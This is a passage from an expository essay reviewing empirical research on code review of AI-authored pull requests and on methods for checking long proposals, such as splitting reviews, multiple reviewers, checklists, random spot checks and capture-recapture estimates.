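The numbers are approximate, partly because the starting shares and the starting volume may not cover exactly the same months. They suggest that the number of pull requests people commented on grew about as much as the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Most of the extra pull requests were therefore either approved without comment or not reviewed by a person.

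Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. This may explain some of the missing human comments, since a person has no reason to repeat what an AI reviewer has already said. Some human reviews were also missing because the company began approving some changes automatically late in the period.

Pull requests that received comments from a human reviewer did not merge faster. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of them took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company kept up with the volume by sending a smaller share of changes through this kind of review.

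### Stable revert rates and unknown escaped defects

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the researchers' model, a developer's AI use by April 2026 was associated with 1.4 times as many reverts but 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. If weaker review had let many more serious defects through, the share of reverts should have risen.

Bug fixes grew to 2.6 times their earlier number, and new features to 2.1 times. He and colleagues had no issue tracker data, so they could not tell whether these fixes repaired old defects or new ones. They tested this indirectly by checking what developers did in the week after merging a change. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository after an AI-authored change than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. The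 developers seem to have been busier in general, without spending an unusual share of their time on repairs.

People also gave AI-authored changes no less scrutiny than others. When the researchers compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, AI-authored changes were about as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. The drop in human review therefore seems to have come from the volume of changes and the company's response to it, with little sign that reviewers trusted AI code more.

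These results count against a sudden collapse in quality, because a large increase in defects per change that break a product within days would probably have shown up as more reverts and urgent fixes. But the same records are compatible with very different detection rates. Suppose that 20 of the first 100 pull requests had a defect and reviewers caught 10, so 10% of changes went out with a defect. If AI-written code had half as many defects per change, 31 of the 310 later pull requests would be defective. Reviewers could have missed all 31 and the rate would still be 10%, even though detection had fallen from 50% to zero and the number of escaped defects had tripled.

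Detection might equally have held steady because AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, but the study did not measure the AI reviewers' accuracy. The test for follow-up fixes is also insensitive. Developers opened a bug fix within a week of 45.5% of their own changes, and many of those fixes must have been unrelated to the change before them. The test does not count repairs by other people or defects that took more than two weeks to surface. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss some defects and maintainability problems.

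### Who reviews AI-authored changes in open source

Human review of AI agents' code has become more common in open-source projects. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues collected the pull request histories of 2,860 GitHub projects that had received code from both people and AI agents for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026, the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for pull requests by people.

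For this trend, the study counts only merged changes, so it leaves out pull requests that went unmerged because nobody had time to review them. An open-source project can let unwanted changes sit, whereas the company had a target for merging changes and still merged 85% by the end. This may partly explain why the trends differ.

Whether a review is independent depends on how one counts the person who told the agent to write the code. The table averages across projects for the whole period, so its figures for unreviewed changes are higher than those for February 2026.

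| People who took part in the review | Pull requests by AI agents | Pull requests by people |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| **Only the author, or the person who ran the agent** | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| **One other person** | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| **Several people** | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Someone other than the person who ran the agent looked at 25% of the agents' pull requests. For pull requests written by people, someone other than the author looked at 48%. If the agent counts as the author, the person who ran it counts as an independent reviewer, and the agents' figure rises to 66%. That person knows what the change was supposed to do, which helps them notice when the agent misunderstood the task, but they may share the agent's blind spots if their instruction was vague.

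Half of the agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 38% of those by people. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers, over time, approved more AI-written changes and commented on fewer of them. A project can send more changes to reviewers even as each reviewer looks less closely.

### How much of the activity evaluates the code

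A person's comment on an AI agent's pull request may just be an instruction to the agent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,616 pull requests by agents with 5,574 by people in the same repositories, and sorted the human comments into instructions to AI agents, commands to other automated tools, and everything else. People visibly took part in about 30% of the pull requests in each group, but 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests.

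The remaining category, which Duma and colleagues call human review, comes to about 43 comments per 100 pull requests written by agents and 74 per 100 written by people. These counts overstate how much evaluation took place, because they include remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). On the other hand, an instruction to fix a particular error shows that the reviewer found one. The researchers did not adjust for the size of the changes, and they counted silent approvals as no review.

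Adding AI reviewers may speed up decisions, but the evidence is hard to interpret. In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects, grouped into three categories by how they had adopted AI reviewers. In two of the categories, reviews started by an AI agent or involving several agents were faster than reviews by people alone. Most combinations of people and AI reviewers also had more "review smells" (warning signs of a poor process).

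Zhong and colleagues measured speed in days per thousand lines, a measure with the same problem as the Cisco charts. If a 100-line change and a 1,000-line change both wait two days, the longer one appears ten times as fast, and in many of these projects agents tended to be involved in larger changes. Some of the warning signs are also nearly automatic, such as the same reviewer, human or AI, handling at least half of an author's pull requests. This is bound to happen if an AI agent reviews everything in a project. The results therefore can't show whether reviewers caught a larger or smaller share of the defects.

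### Predicting review effort from size

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, tried to predict which pull requests would take the most effort to review, using only information available when an agent opens one, such as the number of lines and the types of files. They used 33,707 pull requests by AI agents and classed the fifth with the most reviews and comments as high-effort.

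The model ranked high-effort pull requests above others in about 96% of pairs, and ranking by size alone did so in 93%. On repositories left out of the training data, these figures fell to 83% and 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Size is therefore a good predictor of how much discussion a change will attract in repositories included in the training data, but a much weaker one in other repositories.

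The review effort recorded in these data doesn't necessarily show how much review a change needs. A 1,000-line pull request that someone approved without reading counts as low effort, so a model trained on many such cases would predict little effort for the kinds of changes that reviewers had neglected.

Agents had 28.3% of their pull requests merged within a minute of opening. The median pull request among these changed 68 lines, which would take about 20 minutes to read at 200 lines an hour. Some developers had probably read the code in their AI tool before opening the pull request. The share merged within a minute was 42.9% for OpenAI's Codex and 0.1% for GitHub Copilot, probably more because of how the tools work than how carefully their users read.

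### What reviewers report

The largest survey of reviewers' experience comes from one multinational software company. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 developers, most chosen for their heavy review load, and a subsequent survey of a random sample of developers who had recently commented on code. The survey received 2,590 usable responses, from about 9% of the people emailed. Each developer saw only some of the questions, so the first column below is based on 638 to 905 people per question and the other two on 242 to 317.

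| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More often since AI-assisted coding | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The change was too large** | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| **The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted** | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| **The description lacked needed context** | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| **The code was subtly incorrect** | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| **The author could not explain a change** | 24% | 49% | 26% |
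| **The same kinds of mistakes kept appearing** | 23% | 24% | 32% |

Reviewers were more likely to say that descriptions had improved than worsened, probably because AI tools write them easily. But many also met more authors who could not explain their own changes, so a good description may no longer mean that a person understands the code.

The 40% who reported seeing subtly incorrect code more often could report only the errors they noticed, so their answers don't show whether reviewers got better or worse at detecting errors. Such code may have become more common, or reviewers may have become more alert to it. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that passed review and solved the intended problem but would have broken the usual way of viewing mail. The team realised this only after merging it.

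Developers also reported more strain. Keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%, and 42% felt pressure to review faster more often than before, while 13% felt it less often. Those who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, perhaps because the people with the longest queues had the most reason to try it. In a separate set of questions, 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% thought it had made them worse. These opinions may not reflect accuracy, since the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers became more confident without becoming more accurate.

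Outside that company, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* found a similar increase in workload among its 239 respondents. Since AI-authored pull requests became common in their projects, 77.8% had seen more pull requests to review, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. Low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were a major problem for 25.9%. The researchers recruited some respondents from projects known to receive AI-written code, so these shares may be higher than among programmers in general.

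Agarwal and colleagues also analysed 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads to learn what practitioners believe is happening. A common account is that a heavier load makes reviewers skim and miss more defects. The researchers present this as a hypothesis for others to test. It is consistent with the rise in silent approvals at the company studied by He and colleagues, but it's impossible to tell from those records which approvals followed a careful reading.

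In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 51.0% of the reviewers surveyed said they were more likely to postpone or skip an AI-authored pull request if it was very large and not clearly broken into parts, and 64.9% said the same of those with vague or generic descriptions. Similarly, in the 2018 study, fewer of the invited reviewers took part once changes exceeded about 600 lines. The survey did not cover what happened to the postponed or skipped pull requests. Some authors may have broken them up, and others may have found a less demanding reviewer.

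## Splitting a proposal into smaller reviews

The usual advice to someone facing an 800-line pull request is to ask the author to split it. Google's guidance, quoted in *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?*, is that 100 lines is a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 is too large. An AI agent can divide its own work in moments, so the author's effort is no longer much of an obstacle. But people use "splitting" for at least four different things, which address different reasons for missing flaws:

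| Kind of splitting | Example | What it could help with | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By part** | Four changes of 200 lines instead of one of 800 | Attention that falls towards the end, unrelated edits mixed together | Unchanged |
| **By session** | One reviewer reads the text over several days | Tiredness, or having only an hour free each day | Rises only if the sessions add hours |
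| **By reviewer** | Several people read the same text | Gaps in one person's knowledge, too few hours | Multiplies if everyone reads everything |
| **By question** | One reading for security, another for contradictions | Never looking for some kinds of flaw, or stopping after the first | Usually rises |

The case for splitting a review into sessions just to avoid tiredness is weak, because skilled people working at their own pace do not generally get worse after an hour. Splitting may still help a reviewer who would otherwise have to fit the whole review into one session.

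### The same hour in smaller pieces

Under the random-search model, a reviewer with one hour for 800 lines finds 16% of the defects. If the author splits the change into four pieces and the reviewer spends 15 minutes on each, the time per line and the detection rate stay the same. Four hours of review would raise detection to 50%, whether the reviewer spends one hour on each piece or all four on the undivided change.

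Splitting could still help by getting reviewers to spend more time. Suppose review time grows with the square root of length, so that a 200-line change gets one hour and an 800-line change gets two. The reviewer would find 29% of the defects in the 800-line change if it were left whole and 50% if it were split into four 200-line pieces, because the pieces would get four hours in total. But this gain depends on someone spending two extra hours on review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled, and most of the extra ones got a silent approval or no human review.

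Splitting a proposal can also make it take longer to merge. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* found no relation between size and merge time on GitHub or in 401,790 reviews from two other platforms. If each of eight small changes depends on the one before it and waits as long as one large change would, the work takes eight times as long to merge. Small changes are not always safe either. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, pull requests with two or three files had the highest rate of later bug fixes.

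### One pull request or two

*The effects of change decomposition on code review* tested splitting by part on a small arcade game that a Dutch university uses for teaching. The change under review combined new behaviour for one enemy with an unrelated move of some code that all the enemies shared. The researchers planted three defects in about 100 lines of code across seven files. They randomly assigned 28 developers and students, balanced by experience, to review the change as one pull request or as two.

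| | One pull request (14 people) | Two pull requests (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| **Planted defects found** | 20 of 42 (48%) | 17 of 42 (40%) |
| **False alarms** | 6 | 1 |
| **Suggested improvements** | 7 | 19 |
| **Average review time** | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant (p = 0.03). In screen recordings, reviewers with two pull requests more often opened other files to see how the program used the changed code, which may explain the difference. One reviewer of the combined version complained that only one class used a certain method, but several others used it too, and looking at them would have prevented the mistake. The result is tentative because it depends on seven comments and the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests.

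The experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain in detection. Given how much individual scores varied, the true effect of splitting could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 26 percentage points to a gain of about 12. Splitting would have had to raise detection by about 26 points to have an 80% chance of reaching significance, which was hardly possible because only one of the 28 people found the third defect. The change was also short enough to review in a quarter of an hour, so the result is weak evidence about how splitting would affect a change of 1,000 lines.

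### More people on the same text

If each of *k* reviewers has a chance *p* of finding a flaw, independently of the others, the chance that they all miss it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The formula overestimates detection when reviewers have the same blind spots. In both columns below, a single reviewer finds 30% of the flaws on average. In the right-hand column, each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each flaw in the easier half, and nobody can find the other half.

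| Reviewers | All flaws equally hard | Half easy, half impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 4 | 76% | 49% |
| 8 | 94% | 50% |

When reviewers share blind spots, going from two reviewers to four adds 7 percentage points instead of 25, and the result never exceeds 50%, however many reviewers there are. Reviewers are likely to overlook the same things if they have the same training or have all read the same AI-written summary first.

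In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) tested different team sizes on real work. Over 18 months at Lucent, they randomly assigned 88 inspections of new code to teams of one, two or four reviewers. Some pieces of code went to one team and others to two separate teams. In some of the two-team inspections, the second team started only after the code's author had fixed the defects the first team found. The pieces averaged about 300 lines, and most of the reviewers came from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

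According to the paper's summary, these arrangements did not significantly affect detection, but in the detailed results, single reviewers found fewer defects per thousand lines than pairs did. The researchers dropped single-reviewer inspections after seven. Teams of four found no more defects than pairs, and two pairs working separately found no more than one team of four.

Porter and colleagues found that four reviewers did no better than two, which is surprising because reviewers seldom reported the same defects. If each extra reviewer finds different defects, the total should keep rising. However, larger teams rejected more of the reported issues at the meetings where they compared notes, and some of those may have been real defects. The low overlap is also weaker evidence than it seems that reviewers find different defects. The median inspection found 12 defects per thousand lines, or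 about four in a typical piece of code, and some of those came up only at the meeting. With so few defects, two reviewers could easily have none in common by chance.

The experiment was probably less sensitive than its designers had hoped. In their simulations, five inspections of each kind could reveal a difference of 7.5 percentage points in the detection rate. But the simulations assumed at least 53 defects per thousand lines. The real code had fewer, unless the inspections missed more than three-quarters of the defects, and differences are harder to detect when there are fewer defects. Only 13 inspections had four reviewers. The results are good evidence that pairs do better than single reviewers, but weaker evidence that third and fourth reviewers add nothing.

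Repairing the code between reviews did not reliably help either, and it could be slow. In the only four inspections where two pairs of reviewers worked in turn with repairs in between, the median time from the request to the end of the review meetings was 20 working days, compared with about 10 for the other arrangements.

In *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (1997), the same researchers looked for other reasons why some inspections found so many more defects than others. They concluded that the particular reviewers, code authors and pieces of code accounted for far more of the variation than the size or number of teams. Choosing the right second reviewer may therefore matter more than adding a third.

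### Assigned perspectives

Splitting a review by question can make reviewers look for different things. In perspective-based reading, which Basili, Green and colleagues tested in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, each reviewer takes the role of someone who will use the document. For a software specification, one reviewer drafts a design from it, another writes tests and a third writes a user manual. The tester also answers a list of questions, including whether any other requirement would call for a similar test with a contradictory result. To answer that question, the tester has to compare distant parts of the document, which many reviewers otherwise never do.

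Basili and colleagues ran the experiment with 12 NASA software developers in 1994 and another 14 in 1995. Each person reviewed two specifications using their usual method. Two days later, they learned one of the perspectives and used it to review two more. All the specifications contained planted defects. To estimate what a team would find, the researchers combined the defect lists of three people who had worked alone. The table shows average detection rates from 1995.

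| | One reader, usual method | One reader, assigned perspective | Three readers, usual method | Three readers, different perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General specifications** | 25% | 32% | 48% | 62% |
| **NASA specifications** | 47% | 51% | 79% | 85% |

The general specifications described a cash machine and a parking garage. The improvement for groups of three was statistically significant for both kinds of document. But everyone used their usual method first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The comparison also doesn't show whether mixing perspectives helps, because no group consisted of three people using the same one. In one of the NASA documents, 8 of the 15 defects were found by readers from all three perspectives, so the perspectives partly overlapped. In the cash machine document, this was true of only 5 of the 23 defects that anyone found.

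These results also test the formula for several reviewers. Given the individual detection rates, it predicts that three readers together would find 57% and 69% of the defects in the general specifications, and 85% and 88% in the NASA ones. The combined lists fell 3 to 9 points short of these predictions. Shared blind spots therefore reduced the benefit of adding readers, but three readers still found far more than one. Combining the lists on paper avoided the kind of meeting at which the Lucent teams may have thrown out real defects. The share of defects that no reader can find may also differ between planted and natural defects.

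### Checklists

A checklist splits a review into questions, but each reviewer still has to cover all of them. Basili and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people with a checklist found no more defects than people with no set method. People assigned to look for particular types of defect did about 35% better than either group, and they were no worse at noticing other types. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the research, reports that checklists can help with complex reviews but may hurt performance on simple ones.

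A recent experiment combined splitting by question with splitting by part. Seventy professional Java developers at an outsourcing company in India reviewed the same three changes that Baum and colleagues had used. One group had no aid, and another had an 18-item checklist. A third had a guided version of the checklist, which took them through the relevant items for one class or function at a time and highlighted the corresponding code.

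Neither aid consistently improved detection. The guided version was associated with better results on the small change, and the plain checklist with slightly better results on one of the two large ones. Developers using the guided version took about half an hour longer on average. Detection was very low in all three groups, averaging 12.5% for the small change and 7.5% and 2.4% for the large ones. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, it was about 59% for the small change and 35% for the large ones. Most of the developers in India did not regularly review code, and many could not answer basic questions about what they had read.

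Skilled reviewers may also find a fixed sequence restrictive. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) observed reviewers recommended by others as especially good, and found that they adapted their approach to the change. A plain checklist allows this, which may be why it did better than the guided version on one of the large changes.

### Shorter specifications at NASA

The closest thing to a test of document length was unplanned. In 1994, the developers told Basili and colleagues that the 27-page NASA specifications were too long to analyse in one session, so the researchers shortened them for the 1995 experiment. The average reader's detection rate rose from about 13% to 49%.

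The researchers also moved the experiment from people's desks to a classroom, corrected some inconsistencies in the documents and recruited new participants. These changes affected the general specifications too, where detection rose only from 23% to 28%, so they probably don't explain most of the improvement. But readers of the NASA documents also got a practice session in 1995 that they had not had the year before. Either the practice session or the shorter text could account for much of the difference.

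Even if the shorter text was responsible, the researchers had shortened the documents by removing material, which nobody then had to review. Splitting a 27-page plan into three 9-page pieces still leaves 27 pages to review, along with any contradictions between the pieces that cutting may have eliminated.

None of these experiments shows that splitting a long document preserves reviewers' ability to detect its flaws. Researchers could test this by giving some reviewers a whole plan and others the same plan in pieces, with equal total reading time. The plan would need both local and distributed flaws, because splitting could make local flaws easier to detect and distributed ones harder.

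### Checking AI text one claim at a time

The smallest practical piece of AI-written text to review is a single claim, which a reviewer can compare with its source. Checking each claim separately prevents the reviewer from skimming a fluent paragraph and approving it as a whole. But if few of the claims are wrong, most of the reviewer's objections may be false alarms, as they were for the law students looking for rare documents.

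Researchers have also used splitting to help people supervise AI systems. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The model summarised short sections, then summarised those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the book. People could judge each step without reading the whole book. But someone who compares a summary only with the summaries it was made from can't see what those left out. Wu and colleagues pointed out that the importance of a detail in an early chapter may become clear only much later, as often happens in a mystery novel.

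More recent results show that people can still miss errors when they see only one claim at a time. Participants in the 2025 experiment by Beck and colleagues judged one sentence per screen and still missed most of the conceptual errors. The two doctors who worked sentence by sentence for *FindTheFlaws* often disagreed about which sentences were wrong. In the 2026 experiment with freelancers, guidance that broke each question into separate points did not help.

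None of these studies compared claim-by-claim checking with reading the same text as a whole, so they don't show which finds more errors. Claim-by-claim checking can't catch some flaws, such as omissions. A contract that lacks a limit on damages may contain no false sentences, so a reviewer who checks only each sentence would miss the omission.

### Three approved pieces and a triple charge

Suppose an AI agent builds a payment feature for an online shop and splits it into three pull requests, each with its own reviewer. The first is for the checkout page, which sends a payment request to the server up to three times, waiting 10 seconds for a response each time and ignoring any that arrive late. The second is for the server, which charges the card and waits up to 15 seconds for the bank to confirm. The third is for the code that emails a receipt for every charge.

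All three reviewers approve, because trying again is sensible when a request may have been lost, 15 seconds is a reasonable limit for a slow bank, and the receipts are accurate. One evening, the bank takes 12 seconds to confirm each payment. The page sends requests at 0, 10 and 20 seconds, and the charges go through at 12, 22 and 32 seconds, so the customer pays three times and gets a correct receipt for each payment.

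Each purchase needs an identifying number so that the server can recognise a repeated request. Neither the page nor the server looks wrong without one. A single reviewer of the whole feature might also have missed the omission, but three reviewers who each see one piece have almost no chance of catching it.

Flaws of this kind can arise between any two pieces of a proposal. If four reviewers each take 20 of a plan's 80 claims, no reviewer sees both claims in 2,400 of the 3,160 possible pairs, or about three-quarters of them.

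Checking the links between parts separately could recover some of what splitting loses. Each reviewer would write down what their part assumes about the others and what the others need to know about it. The checkout page's list should include "no answer within 10 seconds means no charge", and the server's should include "an answer can take 15 seconds". Another reviewer would then compare the lists. If the reviewers of the 80-claim plan's four parts each listed five claims, there would be 150 pairs to compare across the lists. At ten seconds each, that would take 25 minutes, compared with 6 hours and 40 minutes for all 2,400 pairs.

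The check works only if the lists include the right claims, and the most dangerous assumptions are often ones nobody has noticed making. Suppose each of the two reviewers has a 70% chance of writing down the relevant line, and the person comparing the lists has an 80% chance of seeing the conflict. The team would then catch the flaw 39% of the time. Having the AI agent write the lists would save effort, but an agent that recognised the assumption about unanswered requests would probably have written the code differently. With software, the team can also run the assembled feature against a simulated bank that responds slowly. A contract or a grant application can't be tested that way before someone signs or funds it, so people have to find the conflicts by reading.

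## Checking a sample and choosing what to read closely

Splitting a proposal doesn't make it shorter, so a reviewer without time to read it all closely must either read everything quickly or skip some parts. In a spot check, the reviewer reads a sample of the parts closely and skims or skips the rest. A small sample can give a fair estimate of how error-prone a proposal is, but it will usually miss a single fatal flaw.

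### Twenty claims out of 200

Suppose a plan makes 200 claims, and a reviewer picks 20 at random and checks them perfectly. If one claim in the plan is false, the reviewer has a 10% chance of finding it, because the sample is a tenth of the plan. If four are false, the chance that all four fall outside the sample is 180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197, or 65%. That leaves a 35% chance of finding at least one.

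| False claims in the plan | Chance that 20 random checks hit at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 40 | 99% |

These checks will almost certainly expose a careless plan, but they will probably miss a single disastrous error in an otherwise good one. To have a 90% chance of including a single false claim in the sample, the reviewer would have to check 180 of the 200 claims. Reviewers also make mistakes. With the original sample, a reviewer who recognises only half of the false claims they check has a 5% chance of catching a single false claim and a 19% chance of catching at least one of four.

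Spot checks are even worse at catching flaws spread across more than one claim. A random sample of 20 claims has about a 1% chance of including both halves of a contradiction. If the reviewer also searches the whole plan for anything that conflicts with each sampled claim, the sample needs to include only one half and the chance rises to 19%, but each check takes much longer.

A plan can contain many false claims even when a random sample of its claims turns up none. If a share *q* of all claims is false, the chance that *n* random checks find no errors is (1 − *q*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians put the 95% upper limit on the error rate at roughly 3/*n*. After 20 checks with no errors, the limit is 15%, or 30 false claims out of 200. (The exact figure for a plan of this size is 26, because the reviewer already knows that 20 claims are sound.) Lowering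 the limit to 1% takes 300 checks with no errors, which is more claims than the plan contains.

A team that receives many plans from the same AI system can pool its checks, for example by checking 20 claims from each of 15 plans. The result describes the system's record on that kind of plan and may stop being valid when the developer updates the model. The rule also requires a random sample, so a reviewer who checks only the first two pages, or only the claims that are easiest to look up, can't use it.

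A reviewer can serve both aims by dividing the checks. When 15 of the 200 claims would each make the project fail if false, the reviewer could check all 15 and pick the other 5 at random. This catches any error among the 15, provided the reviewer has identified the critical claims correctly. But if the 5 random checks find no errors, the reviewer still learns almost nothing about the rest of the plan.

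### A close look at some claims or a glance at all of them

A reviewer with 100 minutes for the 200 claims could spend 30 seconds on each claim or five minutes on each of 20. Which option finds more errors depends on how the chance of detecting an error grows with the time spent on a claim.

Suppose that detection has diminishing returns from the first second, as in the random-search model, and that a reviewer who spends five minutes on a false claim finds the error 80% of the time. A reviewer who spends thirty seconds on it would then find the error 15% of the time. If the plan has one false claim, skimming everything has a 15% chance of finding it, and the spot check has an 8% chance. Skimming does better because each extra half-minute on the same claim adds less to the chance of finding an error than the one before.

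Suppose that a reviewer needs two minutes to understand a claim, and that the same curve starts only after that. A reviewer who skims then finds nothing, and one who spot-checks finds the false claim 6% of the time. Five minutes per claim is close to the best choice in this case. With less time per claim, the reviewer spends too much of the total on understanding claims, and with more, the reviewer covers too few of them.

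Evidence on the real curve is indirect. In *Text Skimming*, Duggan and Payne gave readers only enough time to read half of each document. Skimming the whole document improved memory for important ideas compared with reading half of it properly, but not memory for less important details or inferences. Their eye-tracking analysis, *Skim reading by satisficing*, found that skimmers could direct their attention to the most important information. Skimming a plan may therefore be enough to notice that it has the wrong goal, but may be no better than reading half of it properly for finding a wrong detail or a conclusion that does not follow. However, these experiments measured memory, and the readers were not looking for errors.

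The curve also differs between flaws. In *How many individuals to use in a QA task with fixed total effort?*, Mäntylä, Petersen and Pfahl (2012) asked how to divide a fixed budget of review time between people. According to Mäntylä and Itkonen's summary in *More Testers*, the best number of people depended on the size of the budget and on how the chance of finding each defect grew over time. The 2012 study used the defects that people had found partway through a longer review, so none of its reviewers were short of time. Someone who knows that time is short may read differently from the start.

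*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) measured the curve directly, but with AI reviewers. They checked short briefs, each containing nine financial figures, one of them wrong. Each lookup showed the reviewer one line of a company's accounts. The reviewers corrected 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine, which was enough to check every line. After the first lookup, each additional one raised detection by a steady 8 or 9 percentage points, although Lijo concludes that returns diminish. The first lookup helped more because the reviewers were good at guessing which line to check, and found the wrong figure about twice as often as a random lookup would have. This supports checking the most suspicious claims first, but doesn't show how detection grows with time spent on a single claim.

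Skimming all of an AI-written plan is probably the better way to find glaring errors. A reviewer is more likely to need a minimum amount of time to find flaws that require understanding an argument or comparing two distant passages. The reviewer could skim the whole plan first and then spend most of the hour on a few parts.

### A quick sample to find the worst parts

A first sample can help the reviewer choose what to read closely. *Sample-Driven Inspections*, by Thelin, Petersson and Wohlin, describes a method in which a reviewer reads a fraction of every document, ranks the documents by the faults found, and then inspects the worst ones in full.

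In their example, five design documents of about ten pages each contain 5, 5, 10, 15 and 20 severe faults. The reviewer reads two pages of each and finds 0, 1, 2, 1 and 3. The two documents where the reviewer found the most faults, which contain 10 and 20, then get a full inspection. The reviewer reads 52% of the pages in total, and these contain about 64% of the faults. The ranking isn't perfect, since the reviewer found only one fault in the sample from the document with 15.

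Thelin and colleagues then simulated ten documents with between 10 and 100 faults each, and reviewers who could read only 55% of the material. Choosing documents at random would expose reviewers to 55% of the faults on average. Reading a 20% sample of each document first raised this to a median of 68%, or 63% when faults were unevenly spread within documents. Someone who knew in advance which documents were worst could have reached 77%. The researchers recommend having one reviewer read a sample of 20% to 30%.

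These percentages refer to faults on the pages that reviewers read, and reviewers miss many of those. In the simulation's middle scenario, a single reviewer had about a 30% chance of finding each fault on the pages they read, so they would have found about a fifth of all the faults. Sampling helps a team decide where to look but doesn't improve reviewers' ability to detect faults.

The method worked best in the simulation when the documents differed greatly in quality. *A case study using sampling to improve software inspection effectiveness* (Runeson and Thelin, 2003) applied it to data from industrial inspections of requirements documents. The method beat random selection in most cases, even though the faults were spread fairly evenly.

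AI-written proposals with few flaws would be a harder test of sampling. If a chapter contains two flaws and the reviewer catches 30% of those they read past, they have a 12% chance of finding at least one by reading a 20% sample. They would find no flaws in most chapters, so ranking chapters by the flaws found would be largely luck. The chapter with the fewest errors may also contain a fatal one.

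### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

When two people review the same proposal independently, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many flaws both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of the next catch already have marks. According to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, researchers first applied it to software inspection in 1992. The simplest formula, which El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) explain in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, is:

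total flaws ≈ (flaws A found × flaws B found) / flaws both found

Suppose reviewer A reports 12 flaws and reviewer B reports 10, with 6 on both lists. B found half of the flaws A reported, so B seems to find about half of all flaws, and the total should be about 20. The two lists contain 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain to be found. If the lists had only 3 flaws in common, the estimated total would be 40, with 21 still to find.

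Small counts make the estimate unstable, and if the lists have nothing in common, the formula divides by zero. A version by the statistician Douglas Chapman adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result, which gives 19.4 for the first example.

Shared blind spots are a more serious problem. Suppose a plan has 40 flaws: 20 that are easy to find and 20 that neither reviewer can see. If each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each easy flaw, each will find about 12, with about 7 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 20, because the flaws neither reviewer can see don't affect the estimate.

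*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) found this kind of bias in data from real inspections of requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. The researchers recommend a version of the model that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

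Even a crude estimate may improve decisions. In El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulations of two inspectors, using Chapman's version to decide whether to reinspect a document worked better than the usual practice of never reinspecting. They also cite a literature review in which inspections found 57% of defects on average, so a second inspection would often have plenty left to find. Because the estimates tend to be too low, a high estimate is a good reason to keep reading, but a low one is weak evidence that a proposal is sound.

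Reviewers could also guess how much they have found. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors' guesses had a median error of zero, so the guesses were too high about as often as too low. Individual guesses could still be far off, as they were for the lawyers who searched the documents about the train accident.

### Random audits and the behaviour of authors

Random checks can also reduce errors by making authors more careful. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) simulated 100 competing labs. Labs that put less effort into each study published more papers and reported more false discoveries. The labs with the most positive results were the most likely to produce "child" labs with the same habits. Without audits, this competition drove the rate of false discoveries to its maximum in 99.8% of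 the simulations.

Auditing 1.35% of papers prevented the collapse in 71% of simulations, and auditing 1.94% prevented it in 95%. Audits cut false discoveries from 30.2 to 12.3 per 100 papers. Auditing 1.94% of papers would cost about $15.9 million a year for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

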